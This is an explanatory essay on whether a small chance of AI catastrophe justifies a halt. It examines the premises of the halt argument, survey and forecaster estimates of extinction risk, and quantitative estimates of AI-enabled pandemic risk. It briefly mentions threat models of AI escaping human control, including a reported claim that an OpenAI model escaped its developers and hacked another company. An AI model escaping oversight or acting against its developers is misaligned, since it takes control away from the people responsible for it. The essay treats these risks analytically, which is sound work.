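# Does a small chance of catastrophe justify halting AI? The argument, the engineered-pandemic case and what legislators do with it

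## The argument for a halt and its premises

Proponents of halting AI development argue that advanced AI could kill everyone or help somebody start a pandemic, and that even a modest chance of either is reason enough to stop building more capable systems until researchers can make them safe. They often put the chance of extinction at 10%, and argue that a much smaller chance of a pandemic would justify a halt. Supporters have included AI researchers, some employees of the leading companies and, by 2026, a number of American politicians. Critics dispute the probabilities, the costs of a halt and whether it would work.

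Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills or injures many people, or does damage on a national scale or worse. Extinction, the death of every human being, is a much narrower category. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example a terrorist getting a model's help with a pathogen. In a loss of control, the AI system itself acts against human wishes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

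A pause is a temporary stop to developing more capable frontier models, a ban is a permanent one, and "halt" covers both. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In practice, a long pause can resemble a ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, describes an enforced worldwide moratorium that its designers intend to end but that is "potentially lasting decades".

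### The five premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. AI has a chance *p*, often put at 10%, of causing extinction or a harm of similar size.
2. That loss is so large that *p* is intolerable.
3. The benefits of continuing do not outweigh it.
4. A pause would lower *p*.
5. Nothing less drastic would do as well.

Therefore AI development should pause.

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest versions of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents and defends a draft treaty. They start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But their policy does not depend on that near-certainty. They write that even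 a 10% chance would be unacceptable, and they compare it with the nuclear industry, where societies adopt strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

"Intolerable" in premise 2 can be read in two ways. On the absolute reading, no benefit could justify the risk, so premise 3 is unnecessary. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends something close to this. Its argument is that a society that accepts one gamble with extinction for a good enough reason will accept the next one too, and the risks add up until extinction is nearly certain. Its example is a hundred rounds of Russian roulette, with a million dollars for each round survived. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is (5/6)^100, or about one in 83 million.

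The author allows two exceptions: AI might reduce other extinction risks by more than it adds, or the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny. A commenter found a larger problem with the argument. Success with AI might not be just one more gamble, because a safe superintelligence could prevent later ones. If so, the repeated-gamble argument applies only to gambles that leave future risks unchanged, and the case for a halt depends on the alternatives.

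On the comparative reading, the risk is merely bad enough to need a very large benefit to offset it, and the argument becomes arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance of disaster with a pause, *L* the size of the loss and *B* the value of what a pause gives up. Pausing is then worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

The 10% in the headlines is *p*, the chance of catastrophe without a pause. The benefit of a pause is the reduction in that chance, *p* − *q*. If a badly enforced pause lowered the chance from 10% to 9.5%, the argument for it would rest on half a percentage point, not on the 10% people have heard about. That might still be enough to justify the pause, since half a percent of eight billion lives is 40 million in expectation.

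Public debate often stops at premise 1. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) maps the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares as a tree of claims and notes that "building it causes catastrophe" can be read as just one branch. The decision needs the broader claim that a nation should now shut down its system for developing frontier AI, by treaty, to avoid the catastrophe.

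Scher and colleagues do try to supply the rest. They acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they judge racing ahead to be worse. They insist that a halt must cover every country to lower the risk. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years. Their treaty would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025.

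Scher and colleagues devote much of their defence to premise 5. They argue against waiting to pause until danger appears, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities, and once such a model exists governments would have to police its use as well as its training. They also argue that better defences would not be enough, because some attacks, such as those using biological weapons, are cheap to mount and very hard to defend against. A third alternative is a short pause in which AI systems do the research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble because the early systems doing the research might not be trustworthy.

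The computer scientist Cal Newport proposes a narrower remedy. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he locates the danger in AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks on what they may do. He argues that companies could stop work on these agents with essentially no effect on projected revenue. If that is right, premise 5 fails and most AI development can go on. But Newport also doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, so his remedy addresses a smaller danger than the one Scher and colleagues have in mind.

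### The pandemic version

In a second form of the argument, the harm is an engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately modified or built. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that some steps in making a biological weapon take expertise that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, according to TimesLIVE's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). He called the full danger a "medium-term" risk.

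Every premise changes if the harm is an engineered pandemic rather than AI catastrophe in general. The chance *p* that AI enables such a pandemic is smaller than the chance of all AI disasters together. The loss *L* is smaller too. A pandemic that killed 30 million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would kill fewer than one person in 250. Scher and colleagues themselves write that humanity could probably survive misuse, including biological weapons, and they rest their case mainly on loss of control. With a smaller *p* and *L*, the benefits of continuing weigh more heavily. There are also obvious candidates for a less drastic measure, such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for this in June 2026, warning that AI was eroding the knowledge barriers around biological weapons,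 according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*.

Politicians often combine the two versions. At the 2023 hearing, which focused on biological attack, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said that the experts building these systems "are warning of human extinction". Sanders (2026) also combined them in a letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He wrote that AI had created new viruses, which in the wrong hands could lead to weapons that kill "tens of millions of people". In the next paragraph he wrote that an OpenAI model had escaped its developers' control and hacked another company. He demanded a single pause in response to both. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* explains that the viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and that scientists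 had made them in controlled research. They showed what AI can design but were not themselves dangerous to people.

The mixture is a problem because the 10% figures mostly measure the risk from AI as a whole, with loss of control as a large part, rather than pandemic risk. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In the statement quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he explicitly combines failures of the model with failures of people, organisations and states. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" in these conversations as a catch-all for everything from bad actors with weapons to systems beyond human control.

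The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks separately in his book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review that Ord assigned about ten percentage points of this to AI that does not share human aims and about three to engineered pandemics, whether or not AI is involved. Anyone who cites the 10% as a reason to fear an AI-made virus is therefore using the estimate for a different risk.

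The two dangers would overlap if humans lost control of an AI and it caused a pandemic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, lists "very nasty" biological viruses among the means a hostile AI could use against humanity, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Rules written for human terrorists might not prevent such a pandemic.

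### From an aeroplane to a resignation

The most familiar form of the argument compares developing AI to boarding an unsafe aeroplane. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology made this comparison in a March 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on it. The figures came from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The three wanted to "buy time" for institutions to catch up, and development at "whatever speed enables us to get this right", but they did not demand a halt.

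Two months later Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement issued by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement, quoted in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It lists pandemics as a separate danger, gives no probability and does not mention a pause. Signing it meant endorsing part of premise 1, but no particular remedy.

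The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, gave them weight. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning a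 superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger's claim is narrower than many of the headlines. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself. He did not explain how humans would die. Sanders nonetheless went directly from the warning to a remedy, without addressing the premises about benefits, effectiveness and alternatives. In a statement that Common Dreams carried, he said that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and "that is why" he would introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

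Little in the warnings was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023. One was Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, announced in a nearly identical post that drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the difference in response largely to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres, and points out that a warning can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence for his estimate.

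### What the aeroplane leaves out

Within two weeks, a reader of The Salt Lake Tribune used the plane analogy again in *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), which puts the chance of a crash at "10%-plus". People return to the analogy partly because a 10 percent risk sounds much larger when it applies to a plane they are about to board. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that when Raskin put the question to the television interviewer Lester Holt in 2023, Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!" In the analogy, the warning also comes from the plane's builders, whom passengers have good reason to believe. And it makes a fair point about consent, since most of the people exposed to the risk from AI never agreed to it.

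But Holt loses very little by staying at the gate. He misses a trip, he can take another plane, and his own risk of dying in the crash falls to zero. A passenger flying to the only hospital that can treat a fatal illness might well board. A society that pauses AI gives up whatever the technology would have brought in the meantime. Harari and colleagues acknowledge that this could include a defeat of cancer and solutions to the climate and energy crises, but they reply that the height of the skyscraper does not matter if the foundation collapses. That reply would be sufficient if collapse were certain, but when the chance is 10%, they are assuming what premise 3 has to establish.

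The larger difference is that a passenger can avoid the risk by refusing to board, while a company or country that refuses to build superintelligence is still exposed to the risk from everyone else's. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the result as a trap in which everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because that would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Harari and colleagues respond to the fear of losing to China by arguing that releasing uncontrolled AI at home could be what makes the West lose. That argument concerns the harm a country might do to itself and doesn't address the case in which a rival builds the dangerous system anyway. Proponents of a halt need their treaty to deal with that case.

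Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician, objected to the comparison with aircraft engineers the day after the essay appeared. He argued that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and on data, whereas the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers" from experts who gain when their technology looks powerful. The charge of self-interest fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job. The objection to the numbers is stronger, and some of the people who give them partly concede it. Hinton said in September 2026 that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Axios observes that inside a laboratory a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Such uncertainty is a poor reason to relax, since no regulator would clear an aircraft whose own engineers could not say how likely it was to crash, but it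 does mean that the 10% cannot be treated as a measured probability.

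## What a 10% estimate of extinction means

A 10% estimate of human extinction from AI is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event, or roughly the odds at which they would bet on it. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can calculate a crash rate by dividing past crashes by the number of flights, then check it against next year's flights. Nobody can calculate such a rate for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened.

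Some degrees of belief are still more accurate than others. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow is also judging a single day, but over a few years anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given that number. We have no such series of cases for extinction, so if two well-informed people put the chance at 0.1% and 10%, no record will show who is closer. What an estimate means depends on who gave it and exactly what they were asked.

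### What AI researchers answered

Some of the best-known figures come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. They answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the results are now dated. Grace surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results a year later.

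The team asked three random groups differently worded versions of the extinction question. The first group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The second group, asked about the same outcome "within the next 100 years", gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The third, asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more.

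Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be a more likely cause than all of them together. Yet naming this mechanism in the question seems to have doubled the median estimate. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. A minority of very high answers also pulls the mean above the median, so one speaker can cite a median of 5% and another a mean of 16% from the same question.

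The aeroplane comparison drew on a separate question, which almost everyone answered. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. "Half the engineers" was therefore out of date by 2023, even if it was a fair summary in 2022.

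None of these questions was about extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction. She adds that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

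Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace has a good answer. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the team paid respondents $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, around 50%, for a self-selected audience at Harvard that answered a version of the same question before the event began.

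The wording of the question is a harder problem. In a separate study, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answering as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, since those who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, made a similar point in the comments on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, but another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect would change the estimates drastically. Until somebody repeats the experiment on experts, we can't rule out that the 5% is partly a result of asking for percentages.

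### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared specialists with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. A summary the institute wrote with Hadshar gives the AI results, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Participants forecast individually, then argued in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the most persuasive could win prizes.

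The organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the others would forecast, and earned more the closer they came. Those who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members talk to each other a great deal.

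*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Part of the gap may come from who took part. According to the tournament report, 42% of the experts across all subjects had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

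The institute has since set up a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, supplies the most recent figures in the table below. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. All the figures are medians.

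| Who and when | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
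| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts of 2022 can be quoted as putting the danger at 0.02% or at 12%. This 600-fold difference comes entirely from how the harm is defined and the deadline. Milder definitions give much larger numbers. The median expert of 2026 gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

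The panel's 10%, the nearest recent match to the number in the headlines, is its estimate of the chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. An overall estimate would also require a probability for the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, put the average expert's figure for such a scenario at 23%, but a commenter argued that the institute might well have misreported the answers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is far above any of these medians for a comparable harm and period.

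Changing the question can also shrink a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently expected serious trouble from AI, but later or in a form short of extinction.

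The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions, all resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. It also reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

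This weakens the case for trusting the lower numbers, which rested partly on an expectation of slow progress, but it doesn't close the gap. When the superforecasters assumed in a follow-up survey that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still a tenth of the famous 10%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

Pessimists have also forecast some things well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate. Its members evidently understood where the technology was going, but the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether it will kill people.

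### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard all these figures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, starts from the principle that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

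Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers, for example, have millions of drivers to draw on. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but this would be a forecast about today's systems, and the worry is about later ones.

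Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

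That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely the answers vary. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the chart. Individual opinions range even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from another, Yann LeCun. It also finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

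A good track record can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, the better forecaster's average advantage is on the order of ε², where ε is the 1% floor. That is one part in ten thousand, while individual scores vary by about 0.3 by chance. Telling the two apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion. Somebody who habitually gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance could therefore have an excellent record.

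The reverse mistake is heavily penalized, and under the logarithmic score a forecaster who assigns zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of their range. They also suspect that AI researchers and forecasters are unrepresentative groups. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Grace's finding about researchers who had barely thought about the subject suggests that prior worry does not explain the 5%, but those researchers could still share an exaggerated belief in AI's power.

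Some of the people who run forecasting tournaments accept part of the criticism. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes such tournaments as "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies are hard to find. The dispute is mainly about what the criticism implies for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. They conclude that governments should reject such restrictions and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

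In a comment under the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also be a good one if the risk turns out to be high. This is a serious problem for the essay, which treats one forecast about AI risk as too speculative to act on and then relies on another.

AI Impacts adds that a government cannot avoid guessing, because rushing or regulating a technology is a bet on its benefits and harms. A legislature that weighs expected losses and declines to pause because the estimates are unreliable is implicitly assuming that a pause would lower the risk by less than *B*/*L*, the value of what the legislature would give up by pausing divided by the size of the loss. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that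 explicit probabilities at least make people accountable, since others can track who was right about AI progress.

Legislators also act on judgement elsewhere. They pay for nuclear deterrents although there have been no nuclear wars between great powers from which to calculate a frequency, and financial regulators test banks against hypothetical recessions. These precedents show that governments need not wait for a measured probability, and they give no reason to think that governments need a precise one. A bank can prepare for a severe recession without anyone agreeing on how likely it is, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a kind of policy close to this.

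Their remaining defence is that whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but people whom AI puts at risk without their consent could claim the same protection.

### Whether 0.1% or 10% changes the decision

A percentage given without context is easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15%. A legislator who hears such a number can ask what outcome it refers to, by what date, and what the forecaster assumed governments would do in the meantime.

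An estimate of AI risk depends on an assumption about what governments will do, which is easy to overlook. Another reader of the essay noted that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, whereas AI risk exists only because of human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of building a product. AI risk therefore has no obvious baseline without safety measures. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. A legislature that cited their low estimates as a reason not to have such rules would remove one of the grounds for those estimates.

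Some decisions are the same anywhere in the disputed range. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a measure that cuts it by a fifth saves 160 million of eight billion lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.1%, the same measure saves 1.6 million, which would still justify a good deal of testing and research. The decision to halt AI is more sensitive to the estimate, because a halt could forfeit a large part of AI's benefits. That loss might be justified at a risk of 10% but not at 0.1%.

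The forecasters' priorities fit this pattern. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although the two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction differed about eightfold. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. They were split on speed, with 35% saying that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% saying faster. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival does not explain why more of them did not choose slower progress.

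## How likely an AI-enabled pandemic is, and how deadly

The 10% figures describe AI risk as a whole, so the pandemic version of the argument needs an estimate of its own. Analysts can build one in stages. For a deliberate pandemic, somebody has to want one, have the skill to make the pathogen, avoid getting caught, and release something that spreads instead of dying out. The death toll then depends on the pathogen and on how well governments and health services respond. Multiplying these together gives a rough expected toll for each year:

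people who would try × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that the outbreak spreads × deaths in the resulting epidemic.

So far the first two factors have kept the product small. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare because people with a motive rarely also have the expertise and resources. The article also discusses Amodei's worry that a powerful AI would give that expertise to malicious but otherwise average people, and that sooner or later one of them would use it.

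On this account, AI mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. It could also lead more people to try, by making an attack look feasible, and increase the number of deaths if it helped someone design a worse pathogen. But AI could also reduce the spread and the deaths by speeding up outbreak detection and vaccine development.

An attempt also has to get through many steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that if there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, all seven succeed less than 1% of the time. Olvera argues that AI helps a great deal with the early research but much less with the manual work, so the overall odds stay extremely low. The arithmetic supports this if AI helps with only one step, since making that step certain to work only doubles the odds, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If AI raised every step from 50% to 60%, however,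 the odds would more than triple, to 2.8%. The calculation also ignores the possibility that somebody with enough time could repeat a failed step. A lot therefore depends on whether AI can help people with practical laboratory work.

### From a capability to a death toll

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, gives numerical estimates for the stages of one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. It excludes attacks by states and weapons that do not spread from person to person.

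Righetti imagines a future AI model that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, such a model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic of this kind from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, and he values the increase at roughly $100 billion.

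Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the size of the epidemic that these figures imply:

12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) = 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths.

That is about one person in 5,700. Righetti's table of inputs has a higher figure of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. With that figure, the increase would be about 21,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. The results probably differ because he ran simulations over a wide range for every input, and the middle result of a simulation need not equal the product of the inputs in his table.

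In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. This is because most of the newcomers lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti expects them to make attempts at no more than a fifth of the rate of people who have one. He leaves the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at about 20% and does not change the deaths per epidemic, so the added risk in this scenario comes only from more people being able to attack. If AI also helped to identify new viruses capable of causing epidemics, he estimates that the expected death toll could reach 50,000 a year.

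These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance in the AI scenario is 0.15% to 13%, and his range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. The upper end is much further from his central estimate of 14,000 than the lower end is, so averaging over the whole range gives a figure well above 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were a little lower, with AI raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths to 8,000. But they worked within Righetti's framework and had seen his numbers, so their agreement is only modest support for his estimates.

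### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a wider class of events. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test on fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

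Only the increase of 1.2 percentage points is due to AI, since the experts thought the 0.3% risk would exist without these new capabilities. The 0.3% may include more than terrorism, because the institute defined "human-caused" in a later survey to cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The figures are yearly, whereas the well-known 10% estimates usually cover decades. If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% if it stayed at 0.3%. That probability is large, but such an epidemic might kill 100,000 people rather than all eight billion.

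Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3 model. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that month that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

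Once the condition had come true, forecasters put the yearly risk below the 1.5% that the study, taken literally, would now imply. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median answer for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. The two studies had different respondents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the experts in the first study overestimated how reliably a high test score shows that AI can help people in a real laboratory.

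In the first study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models closed and stopped users from getting around the safety controls, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI.

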